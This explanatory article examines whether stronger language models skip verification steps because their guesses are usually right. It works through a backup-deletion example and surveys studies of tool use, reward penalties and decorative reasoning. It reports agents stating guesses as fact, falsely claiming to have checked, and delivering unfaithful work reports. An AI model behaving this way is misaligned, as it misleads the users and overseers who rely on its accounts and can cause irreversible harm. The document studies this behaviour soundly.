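# Do More Capable AI Models Skip Verification Because They Guess Right More Often?

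## What counts as skipping a verification step?

Large language models such as Claude and the GPT series can answer a question from what they learned in training, or they can look something up first. A verification step, or check, is an action a model takes to find out whether a belief or result is right before relying on it, such as reading a file, running a test or searching the web. Models leave out some of these steps, including quick ones. One possible explanation is that models have improved, and a model that usually guesses right gains less from checking. Testing this explanation requires a careful definition of a skipped check.

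Suppose a company copies its files every night, and a small in-house program called `tidyup` deletes the old copies. An employee asks an AI system to list the backups that `tidyup` would delete, without deleting anything yet. The system's training contained nothing about `tidyup`. It could run `tidyup --help`, which would take well under a second and print a page explaining the options. It could also guess that `-n` means a trial run that changes nothing, as it does in several well-known commands, including `rsync` and `git clean`, and run `tidyup -n` without checking. The guess would probably be right. But if it is wrong, for example because `-n` sets the number of backups to keep, the command would delete some backups.

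The core of such a system is a model, which consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) describes how the weights turn a request into probabilities for the next fragment of text, one fragment at a time. When Claude calls a function that does not exist, Hallie explains, the weights have produced a sequence that looks plausible given the patterns in training; no lookup has failed. The same process would produce `tidyup -n`. A model's prior is what it treats as likely before it looks at the case in hand, here that `-n` means a trial run. A guess is an answer that the model takes from its prior without checking, and it can read exactly like a fact that the model has looked up.

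The model needs tools to do anything with backups. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the model, which the model uses by writing a call and its inputs (a tool call). An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, making tool calls and receiving the results. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. It might write "`-n` is usually a trial run, but this program is unfamiliar", and then may or may not open the help page. Running `tidyup -n` and running `tidyup --help` are both tool calls, but only opening the help page is a check.

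Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Developers measure it with benchmark scores, sometimes merged into one index, and researchers who compare models within one family often use size as a stand-in. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90% sure of each of a hundred guessed options, about ninety should be right. Confidence can mean what the model writes or what its behaviour implies, and the two can differ. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

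### Looking outside and looking again

Reading the help page, trying `tidyup -n` on a folder of scratch files and searching the company's documentation are external checks because they bring in information that the model did not have. In an internal check, the model goes back over its own reasoning. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, similarly sorts self-correction methods by whether the feedback comes from the model itself or from tools, search engines and people. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that the two should be kept apart because an improvement after outside feedback does not show that the model could have found the mistake alone.

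An internal check is close to useless for `tidyup`, because however long the model reflects on `-n`, it can only check its guess against the same prior that produced it. Agreement among several answers doesn't help either if they share an origin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which three results agreed but added no independent evidence, because all three descended from the same failed attempt. In arithmetic and logic, by contrast, reasoning can catch an error because everything needed to find it is already on the page. On the combinatorial puzzles of *MathConstraint* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 18.5% without tools and 70.5% with them, and the study treats tool budget and written reasoning as partly interchangeable. A reasoning model that makes fewer tool calls than its predecessor may therefore have moved some of its checking into its reasoning, which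 a count of tool calls would miss.

The count can also err in the other direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the term "confirmatory tool usage" for runs in which a large reasoning model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, used Python to verify its own thoughts. Other models use Python to get the answer, and a log that records only the number of Python calls doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

External checks also differ in how conclusive they are. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) separates weak verification, an easily obtained score that approximates the truth, from strong verification, such as running the code or having a person inspect it. A help page falls between the two because it is quick to read and usually right, but sometimes out of date. And an agent can run a check that tests the wrong thing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a spatially impossible task that none of eleven models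 recognized as impossible. Some of them ran a verification tool that checked only timing and treated its approval as conclusive. An agent would make the same mistake if it ran `tidyup --version`, got a clean reply and carried on.

### Skipped, unnecessary, silent or falsely reported

A skipped check is one that was available and worth making, but that the model did not make before it asserted something or acted. Whether a check is worth making depends roughly on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how bad that would be and how much effort the check takes. Suppose the log shows that the agent typed `tidyup -n` and never opened the help page. Opening it may be unnecessary if the folder holds only scratch files, but if the folder holds the company's only backups, the agent skipped a check, even if its guess turns out to be right.

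Whether a check is unnecessary also depends on the model. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines necessity separately for each model. A model is asked the same question ten times without tools, and it counts as needing a tool for that question if it gets any of the ten wrong. A calculator can then be necessary for one model and redundant for another on the same sum.

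Leaving out a needed check still doesn't always count as skipping it, because the check may not help. An agent that doesn't open a help page full of errors, for example, has skipped nothing of value. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, separate need from utility (whether the tool improves the answer) and from affordability (whether the improvement justifies the cost). When they made GPT-OSS-120B search the web before describing people and things, 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling without search got better, but 32% of those that had already been good got worse.

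Skipped checks are hard to count because an observer who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the agent skipped a check or did it silently. The agent may have read the `tidyup` help page an hour earlier in the same session, or worked through the question in reasoning that the employee never sees. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, notes that the model's thinking counts toward the output limit even when the system does not return it to the user.

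An agent that types `tidyup -n` without reading the help page and reports, "I confirmed in the help page that this is a trial run," has both skipped a check and told the employee something false. This is worse than saying nothing, because the employee now has a reason not to look. Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's testing of each new model, label these two failures separately. The card for Claude Mythos 5 defines "skipped cheap verification" as "stating an easy-to-check guess as fact" and "fabrication" as inventing details that the model never observed. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since Anthropic labels one false claim of end-to-end testing only as skipped verification.

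Detecting a false report requires a record to compare it with. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares what a coding agent says it finished with the actions in its log, and counts a report as unsupported only when the log contradicts it. An honest report of the tests the agent ran still counts as supported if the code later fails a hidden test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) instead collects cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. These cases are clear examples, but they give a poor estimate of how common false reports are because they exclude any that nobody challenged.

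### Three claims in one question

The idea that capable models skip verification because they guess well makes three claims: stronger models check less, they do so because their guesses are better, and the result is harmful. The first could be true without the second, and the first two could be true without the third.

The claim that stronger models check less often is not obviously true. Hallie, who works on Anthropic's coding tool, writes that on routine work at the same effort setting, the larger model uses more tokens (fragments of text) because of "extra verification steps". This practitioner's remark suggests the opposite, though no published data supports it. Testing the claim requires giving models of different strength the same tasks, instructions and settings, then counting their checks, including silent ones but excluding tool calls that verify nothing.

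Testing the claim about cause requires an experiment that changes how well the model can guess without changing the model. For example, an agent could be given the familiar-looking option `-n` in half its runs and a meaningless one such as `--zq` in the other half. If it opens the help page only for `--zq`, the quality of its guess is driving the choice. If guessing also explains a difference between two models, that difference should shrink when neither has anything to guess from. Researchers offer this kind of explanation more often than they run this kind of experiment. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) attribute a drop in tool use among mid-sized models to overconfidence, but they acknowledge that their evidence is call counts and sample transcripts, with no controlled change in confidence.

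Models can also skip verification for reasons other than guessing right. Cheng and colleagues used simple classifiers on four models' internal activity and found that most mismatches between needing a tool and calling one arose after that activity already reflected whether the model needed the tool. When such a model needs a tool but doesn't call it, the omission is hard to attribute to a good guess.

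The claim about harm concerns outcomes, so the relevant measure is the delivered error rate, the share of final outputs that are wrong after any checks. Suppose a weaker agent would guess wrong 20% of the time but opens the help page in 90% of cases, and the page always corrects it. Its delivered error rate is 2%. A stronger agent that would guess wrong 4% of the time and opens the page in 50% of cases has the same rate. The stronger agent checks far less but does no more damage, unless its errors affect the only backups while the weaker agent's affect scratch files. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues observed a similar pattern in one model family. As model size grew from 2 to 27 billion weights, the models found a helpful tool less often, yet their overall success on long division rose from 46% to 88%.

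### Why a falling count proves little

If this year's model makes half as many checks as last year's, many things besides better guessing could explain the drop.

How often a model calls tools depends heavily on the prompt's wording. In the long-division experiment, each model had between 4 and 20 tools with meaningless names, one of which would return the answer. Qwen3.5 27B made 0.2 tool calls per problem when the prompt only mentioned that the tools existed, and 5.6 when the prompt added that exactly one tool could solve the problem. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests every model under five wordings, from "tool use is mandatory" to a ban on tools. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that giving models tools can make comparisons between them more sensitive to wording, and recommends that evaluators report call frequency under several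 wordings.

It may be easier to be misled by effort settings. Many current models accept a setting that controls how much work they put into a request, and Anthropic tells users that a lower setting means briefer thinking and fewer checks. Defaults change between generations. Claude Opus 5 and earlier Opus models run at high effort unless the user says otherwise, while Opus 5.5 runs at medium. OpenAI's defaults moved the other way, from "none" for GPT-5.1 to medium for the later GPT-6.1 Terra, according to OpenAI's guide. Someone who compared generations at their defaults could therefore find that newer Claude models check less and newer GPT models check more, even though capability played no part in either result. Using the same setting for each model does not fully fix this, because a given level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5. Turning off written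 reasoning can also reduce checking. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a coordinating model without written reasoning often stopped at a plausible guess from memory and never verified it.

Training also gives models habits that don't follow from their capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's capability index, 155.5 against 154.1. But when the task was to speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 achieved a 33-fold speedup and Opus 4.7 a 51-fold one. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up work and judged the result sufficient, although its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. This shows that thoroughness can fall while measured capability rises, although stopping early is not the same as skipping a check.

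It is more informative to measure how often a model checks when the chance of error and the stakes are held fixed. The arithmetic results of Cheng and colleagues show how much difference holding the chance of error fixed makes. The percentages below are derived from their counts for 4,000 problems on which a calculator was available.

| Model | Problems on which it needed the tool | Called it, all problems | Called it when needed | Called it when not needed |
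|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 28% | 25% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 19% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 18% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 49% | 76% | 45% |

The larger Llama model used the calculator a third less often overall than the smaller one, mostly because it made fewer calls that it did not need. On problems that each model could not reliably solve alone, the two called it at practically the same low rate. In the Qwen family, by contrast, the larger model used the calculator more often in every column. That pattern did not hold on factual questions with a search tool, where the smaller Qwen model searched more often when it needed to.

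A model can search about as often as it should but on the wrong questions. In the web-search task of Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of questions, close to the 39% that would have been best in hindsight. It scored 0.85, the same as with no searching, while the hindsight policy scored 0.94. Some of that gap is luck that no policy could have predicted, but the model evidently made many of its searches on the wrong questions.

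In the table, "needed" covers both a problem that the model gets wrong once in ten tries and one that it always gets wrong, though a good guesser ought to treat them differently. The stakes also never vary, since a wrong product has no consequences for anyone. For `tidyup`, a better test would first measure how often each model guesses an option correctly without the help page. It would then compare models only on options they are about equally likely to guess correctly, once on scratch files and once on the only backups.

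## Why would a better guesser check less?

How much a model gains from a check depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, d the chance that a check catches and fixes a wrong guess, L the loss from an uncorrected error, and c the resources the check uses, measured in the same units as L.

An agent that acts on its guess loses (1 − p)L on average. An agent that checks first pays c, and it still loses (1 − d)(1 − p)L on average because the check misses some errors. The check therefore saves d(1 − p)L, and it pays when

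d(1 − p)L > c.

For `tidyup`, suppose that reading the help page counts as a loss of 1, deleting a needed backup counts as a loss of 50, and the page corrects a wrong guess 90% of the time. Reading the page is then worthwhile as long as p, the chance that the guess about `-n` is right, is below about 0.978. If p is 0.95, reading the page prevents an average loss of 2.25. If p is 0.99, it prevents only 0.45, which is less than the loss of 1 from reading it. If the folder holds the company's only backups and deleting them counts as a loss of 5,000, the threshold rises to about 0.9998, and hardly any guess is reliable enough to justify skipping the page.

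Greater capability raises p, which lowers the value of a check. It can also raise d, which increases that value, since a stronger model writes better tests and misreads fewer help pages. The effect of p should eventually be larger, because d cannot exceed 1. If a model goes from catching half of its errors to catching all of them, the value of a check doubles, but going from 80% to 98% right cuts that value to a tenth.

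In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) state much the same rule for tools in general. An ideal model calls a tool only if the call improves its chance of a right answer by enough to justify the extra resources used. Their rule also allows for tools that make answers worse. When they gave six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, access to Python on school arithmetic problems that the models mostly solved unaided, average accuracy fell from 93% to 86%. Part of the drop may be chance, because they had picked problems on which the models scored well without tools. Even a 2% chance that reading the help page would turn a right guess into a wrong one would lower the threshold in the `tidyup` example from 0.978 to about 0.957.

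### Fewer checks without more errors

A model that follows this rule will check less as it improves, but it won't necessarily deliver more errors, as the earlier comparison of two `tidyup` agents showed. The table gives a similar comparison and includes exceptions to the usual pattern. It assumes that checks never fail and that tasks are chosen for checking at random.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
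|---|---|---|
| Tasks checked | 90% | 10% |
| Guesses right on ordinary tasks | 80% | 98% |
| Delivered error rate on ordinary tasks | 2% | 1.8% |
| Guesses right in shifted cases | 40% | 60% |
| Delivered error rate in shifted cases | 6% | 36% |

The bottom two rows cover shifted cases, which look familiar but for which the usual answer is wrong. Both models get some of these right by giving an unusual answer, and the stronger model gets more right. But if neither detects the change, both keep checking at their old rates, and the stronger model delivers six times as many errors as the weaker one.

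With these numbers, the stronger model delivers more errors overall once shifted cases make up more than about one task in 150.

Random placement is a pessimistic assumption, though, because a model that is right 98% of the time on average is usually surer of some answers than of others. Suppose that in 1,000 ordinary tasks the stronger model has a 99.8% chance of being right on 900 and an 82% chance on the other 100. Under the rule, with the figures from the `tidyup` example, it should check only those 100. It then makes as many checks as before but delivers about 2 errors instead of 18.

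In a shifted case, the effect of aiming checks depends on whether the model doubts its guess. It would doubt an unfamiliar option such as `--zq` and check it. A misleading `-n` would fall among the 900 tasks where the model feels sure, so it would never check and would deliver all of its wrong guesses, 40% instead of 36%. Well-aimed checks therefore remove most everyday errors but none of those made with high confidence. If the misleading cases fell within the tenth of tasks that the weaker model leaves unchecked, it too would deliver all of its wrong guesses, which is 60% of those cases.

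### How training could produce the habit

Training can lead a model to behave as if it had worked out these sums, even if it never does. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an attempt earns 1 for a right answer and loses a small amount k for the extra step of checking. The average gain from checking is then d(1 − p) − k.

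With d at 0.9 and k at 0.05, a model that guesses right 60% of the time gains 0.31 by checking, while one that guesses right 90% of the time gains 0.04. Above roughly 94%, the gain is negative, so training pushes the model to skip the check.

This formula no longer includes L, so a wrong sum and a deleted backup each lose one point unless the developer scores them differently. Between 94.4% and 97.8% accuracy, training would therefore discourage a check that the owner of the backups would want. At 96%, for example, the check loses 0.014 points in training, but in the `tidyup` example it saves 1.8 and uses only 1.

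The details of common training methods could strengthen the effect. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt is scored by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If a model is right 98% of the time without checking, eight unchecked attempts will all be right about 85% of the time, compared with about 17% for a model that is right 80% of the time. When every answer in a group is right, only the penalty makes the rewards of checked and unchecked attempts differ. Dividing by the small spread then makes this slight difference affect training as much as a large one would.

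Rare exceptions barely change the average benefit of checking. Suppose that one training task in a thousand is a shifted case in which the 98% model guesses right only 60% of the time. The average benefit rises from 0.0180 to 0.0183, still far below a penalty of 0.05 for checking. If the model can't tell the shifted case from the ordinary tasks, it skips the check there too.

This argument is derived from a simplified reward and relies on three assumptions, any of which could be false: that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour, that checking carries some penalty for the model, and that nothing else in training favours checking.

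### What happens when developers reward brevity

Researchers were teaching models to skip steps before length penalties became common. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* (2024), Liu, Guo and colleagues noted that people take shortcuts as they gain practice, whereas models have no built-in motive to do so. They told two small models, Llama 2 7B and phi-3-mini, to solve problems in fewer steps than usual, kept the correct short solutions, and trained the models on a mixture of short and full solutions for five rounds.

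On an algebra-like puzzle with unfamiliar symbols, Llama 2's average solution fell from 3.2 steps to 2.4, while its accuracy stayed above 99%. On somewhat harder puzzles with symbols that were not in its training data, accuracy rose from 86% to 91%. Skipping steps did not lower accuracy here, but the skipped steps were part of the working, not checks. The researchers kept a short solution only if it reached the right answer, so training never rewarded a shortcut that failed.

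A penalty per step gives a model a reason to check less, which Liu and colleagues had to create by instruction. According to the derivation, this reason should prevail as the value of checking falls. Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured such a fall in *Tool-to-Self*. They trained a model that reads images and text to use image tools, and compared its accuracy with and without the tools during training. The tools' advantage peaked at 6.4 percentage points and then shrank to 3.6. The task score was still rising as the advantage shrank, so they infer that the model's unaided accuracy was catching up.

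The advantage didn't shrink for every kind of question. The system shrank images before the model received them, and Cui and colleagues separated questions that could still be answered from the smaller image from those whose decisive detail had been lost. At the peak, training with tools had taught the model to answer an additional 19% or so of the first group without using tools, compared with training without them. For the second group, the figure was about 2%, no more than noise. A model can learn to do a tool's calculation itself only if it receives the information that the calculation needs. The contents of a help page for an in-house program are missing in the same way as the lost details, although a better guesser may still guess them correctly more often.

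Whether a model makes fewer tool calls as their advantage shrinks depends on the penalty for each call. Zeng and colleagues first trained models with a reward for right answers and no penalty for calls. On contest mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls per problem to 6.8, more than the researchers estimated a right answer could reasonably require. This fits the rule, since a call with no penalty is worth making for even a tiny improvement. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on right answers. Average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7B model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32B model. Average accuracy fell by about a point for the smaller model and rose by about a point for the larger.

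Their results by benchmark also fit the prediction that a penalty removes more calls where the model guesses better. The 7B model's calls fell by about 86% on grade-school problems and 63% on contest problems, while the 32B model's fell by about 80% and 56%. However, many of these calls were used to work out problems rather than check answers, so the figures are only indirect evidence about verification.

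They also found that Qwen3-8B's tool calls didn't become rarer as its unaided accuracy rose from question to question. It made an average of 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without tools, and often none on questions it almost always got wrong. Contrary to the simplest version of the argument, good guessing alone evidently doesn't lead a model to make fewer calls.

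Two other studies also found more tool calls after training. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports that redundant calls grew steadily as Qwen3-4B learned to answer questions with tools. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), training on a number puzzle raised calls per attempt from below one to about one, and accuracy also rose.

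The timing and design of a penalty also matter. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether. The rule suggests that this happens because a model that hasn't yet learned to use a tool well has a low d, so a call may not be worth making even when the model's guesses are poor. *AdaTIR* (2026) compares an earlier method for reducing calls, which lowered accuracy by up to 14.2%, with a penalty that accounts for problem difficulty. The difficulty-based penalty cut calls by 44% on a set of contest problems and raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

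The clearest evidence about checking itself comes from length penalties, which discourage every written step. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, trained a 7-billion-weight reasoning model with a reward for right answers plus a bonus for short ones. Among right answers to the same problem, the shortest scored twice as much as the longest. They counted the tokens between words such as "wait", "check" and "but" as a rough measure of how often the model reconsidered its work.

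On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the gap between such words grew from 105 tokens to 814, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. Training with the accuracy reward alone left the gap at 98 and raised accuracy slightly, so the bonus was responsible. On AIME 2024, a much harder contest for strong high-school students, the gap grew only from 85 to 99, and accuracy rose from 48% to 50%. Deng and colleagues explain that on hard problems the model needs reflection to earn the accuracy reward at all. This matches the derivation, where checks disappear first on problems the model can usually solve without them. The model still lost accuracy on GSM8K, so some of the checks it dropped there had been useful.

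The match isn't perfect. The model began with nearly the same accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, as on GSM8K, but the gap on MATH500 grew only from 108 tokens to 128. If the value of checking depended only on final accuracy, the gap should have grown similarly on both sets. The first guess may be less reliable on MATH500, with checking bringing the final accuracy up to the same level, but the word counts aren't enough to confirm this. On a set of Chinese entrance-exam problems, accuracy dropped by almost ten points although the gap widened only modestly, so the bonus must also have removed useful working.

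A heavy enough penalty on length can raise a model's reward even as it gets more answers wrong. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a run in which a model with one billion weights earned 1 for a right answer and lost 0.005 for every token. Its GSM8K solutions shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the reward formula, its average score on those problems rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, because the reduction in the token penalty outweighed the loss from wrong answers. On GSM-Hard, which differs from the training problems, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1%. Most of what this model cut must have been basic working, since a 78-token solution leaves little room for checks.

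Shorter reasoning doesn't always contain a smaller share of verification. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), a length-based reward reduced the share of backtracking, in which the model abandons an approach and tries another, from over 30% to just above 10%, while the share of verification stayed stable. A stable share of a shorter text can still mean fewer checks, but this is far from the collapse that Deng and colleagues saw on easy problems.

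These experiments support a conditional version of the argument, that training removes more steps on easy problems when the model is penalized for taking them. None varied only how well a model guesses, and none tested whether models also skip steps on problems that look familiar but break the usual pattern.

### Grading that rewards guessing

A model that can't check, or whose check is inconclusive, can still answer "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

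"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a request for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be answered only if the model knows it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date is right about once in 365 tries. Those odds are too low to justify giving a user a date, but guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining on a test that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

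Right-or-wrong grading creates a different incentive from a penalty on steps. It rewards checking, because a check makes a right answer more likely, but it doesn't reward stopping without an answer when no check settles the matter. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since the grading still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't find the answer.

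They propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and penalizing errors accordingly. If the required confidence is t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and at t = 0.9 it is 9. A model that is 30% sure and guesses under the 0.75 rule loses 1.8 points on average, so it should abstain.

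The same change would make checking more valuable, although Kalai and colleagues don't present it for that purpose. A penalty of 9 in effect puts L back into the reward, so correcting a wrong answer is worth 10 points instead of 1. In the training example above, with d at 0.9 and each check reducing the reward by 0.05, the point at which checking stops being worthwhile would move from 94.4% to 99.4%.

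The argument about abstention is mathematically sound, but it is less certain how much of models' guessing it explains. This is because developers also train on rewards that don't resemble public benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment showing that a model trained under the new grading guesses less.

### When training increases checking

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to check more. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two models, Qwen and Llama, with three billion weights each, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%, and Qwen verified and backtracked more as its score rose.

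To test whether those habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on worked examples containing them before starting reinforcement learning. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. Examples filled with meaningless text of the same length gave no such benefit. During reinforcement learning, verification and backtracking grew stronger, while some other habits from the examples faded.

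The rule also explains this result. A first attempt at Countdown is usually wrong, a quick sum almost always reveals the mistake, and the training didn't penalize extra steps. So p is low, d is high and c is close to zero, which makes checking well worth it. Before any of this training, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also generally showed more of these habits than the 3B version.

Later in training, Qwen's behaviour changed again. It stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and instead tried one combination after another without comment. Gandhi and colleagues describe this as implicit checking. Someone counting verification phrases in the text would have recorded a decline in checking.

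Reasoning models often keep checking long after they have a right answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng et al., 2025) located every point where eight such models reached a candidate answer to a mathematics problem, and treated everything after the first candidate as reflection. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer. The share that corrected a wrong answer was mostly under 2%. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

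Those few points are worth having when tokens are free, which may be why training leaves the habit in place, but users pay for tokens. Kang and colleagues cut token use by 24.5% by stopping the models early, and accuracy fell by at most 2.9%.

They also found that training on solutions with more checking mostly improved models' first answers. They trained two small models on solutions that included either one or six candidate answers, with the same total number of tokens. The models trained on six candidates scored about 4 points higher, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection afterwards.

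The extra checking is also poorly targeted. Kang and colleagues found that models reflected more on easy problem sets than on hard ones, the reverse of what the rule recommends. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that models write about as much after a first step that is already enough to reach the right answer as after one that leads to a wrong answer. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes a ByteDance study in which one model had the right answer after 500 tokens, then used another 452 to recheck and reword it. More than half of the correct answers in that study contained such unnecessary steps, and stronger models did barely better.

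Other results make this less odd. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that reflection increases with the complexity of the problem and is excessive in wrong solutions. This may be compatible with Kang and colleagues' result, since they counted only reflection after a first answer, and on a hard problem much of the reconsidering happens before that answer. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the result. Despite the headline, most of the ten models in that study wrote more on harder tasks.

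### Written checks that change nothing

The discussion so far has counted every written check as a real one, but a model can write "let me verify this" and then give the answer it would have given anyway. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's answer. They slightly altered the numbers in one step, asked for the answer at that point, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too. The second condition matters because a step can seem useless if earlier steps already contain the same result.

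Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its average effect is no more than half a percentage point. On MATH, another set of competition problems, almost 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's reasoning were decorative by this measure, as were about 35% in Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the least influential half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy.

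Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-verification. In one example, the researchers corrupted the numbers before a verification step but left the step itself correct, and the model ignored the step and gave a wrong answer. In another, the model followed the verification step and recovered, though the two passages would look equally careful to a reader.

Models may still be able to use the steps they ignore. Zhao and colleagues could make the model take a decorative verification step into account and correct an earlier error by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity during that step. Larger models also generally wrote fewer decorative steps, which is mildly encouraging, though Kimi-K2.6 wrote more than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B.

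Easy problems may exaggerate the share of written steps that are decorative, because a model that already knows the answer doesn't need them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that task difficulty affects how much the written steps matter. It distinguishes three responses to a corrupted step. If a solution about apples is changed to say that someone buys 7 instead of 3, the model may carry on as though it still said 3, point out the mistake and fix it, or accept the 7 and get the wrong total. The model has visibly checked the step only if it points out the mistake.

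These experiments require reading and changing a model's full reasoning text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning. Outsiders therefore can't yet measure how many of the strongest models' written checks affect their answers. The researchers interviewed in the article agreed that negative findings about smaller open models may not always hold for the newest ones.

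## Do stronger models use tools less often?

Anyone who runs a model with tools can count its tool calls, even if the developer hides its reasoning. The clearest sign that stronger models make fewer calls comes from Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues, who used a game and an arithmetic task to test whether a model finds a useful tool without being told to look for one.

### The vault game

In the game, a model must open nine to eleven locked doors within a fixed number of actions. Each time it searches a door, it finds a key to a random door, often a key it already has, and a fragment of a larger object. There are two to four types of fragment, and one pair combines into a machine that makes the key to any door. The model can either keep searching until it has every key or build the machine. The objects are named with single letters, so the model can't use what it learned in training to work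 out which ones to combine.

With ten doors, the budget is 47 actions. A good player builds the machine, because a model that tries to build it has about a 99% chance of finding the fragments in time, even with four types, while plain searching succeeds about 81% of the time.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the success rate S into parts:

S = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the model ever holds the right fragments, R is the chance that it then builds the machine, E is the chance that it wins after building it, and G is the chance that it wins without the machine.

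Each model played 180 games. Larger models generally won more often and had higher C and E, but R fell with size. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and Qwen3.5 27B built it less often than Qwen3.5 4B. The decline wasn't steady, because the smallest Qwen3.5 model and three older Qwen2.5 models, including one with 72 billion weights, built it so rarely that the researchers left them out of the main charts.

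The single-letter names mattered. In a trial with pronounceable nonsense names, Opus made up a hint about fusing three objects, then several objects that weren't in the game. The names prompted it to guess instead of looking, and its guesses were bad.

### Long division with unlabelled tools

The arithmetic task is the long-division experiment mentioned earlier, in which one of several tools with meaningless names supposedly returns the answer. The task isolates R because the model has everything it needs at the start. The tools take no input and share one description, which states only that calling them may or may not help. The token budget is generous (15,660 tokens for a 12-digit problem with eight tools), but the prompt describes it as strict and instructs the model to act efficiently.

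During the runs, every tool returned "no result". The researchers then scored each run once per tool, as if that tool had been the one that worked, and counted it as found if the model had called it before answering. The discovery rate is therefore roughly the share of tools the model tried. It depends on whether the model keeps trying after failed calls, as well as on whether it calls a tool at all.

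The table shows results for Qwen3.5, the newest of the three Qwen families in the experiment. The last column shows results when the models were also told that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem.

| Qwen3.5 model | Tool calls per problem, no hint | Discovery rate, no hint | Discovery rate, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 4B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 9B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
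| 27B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Without the hint, the 2B model solved 35 of 180 problems by hand, and the 27B model solved 157. Runs without a tool call rose from 61 to 154. In a typical run, the small model wrote that it would try all the tools, while the large one started dividing.

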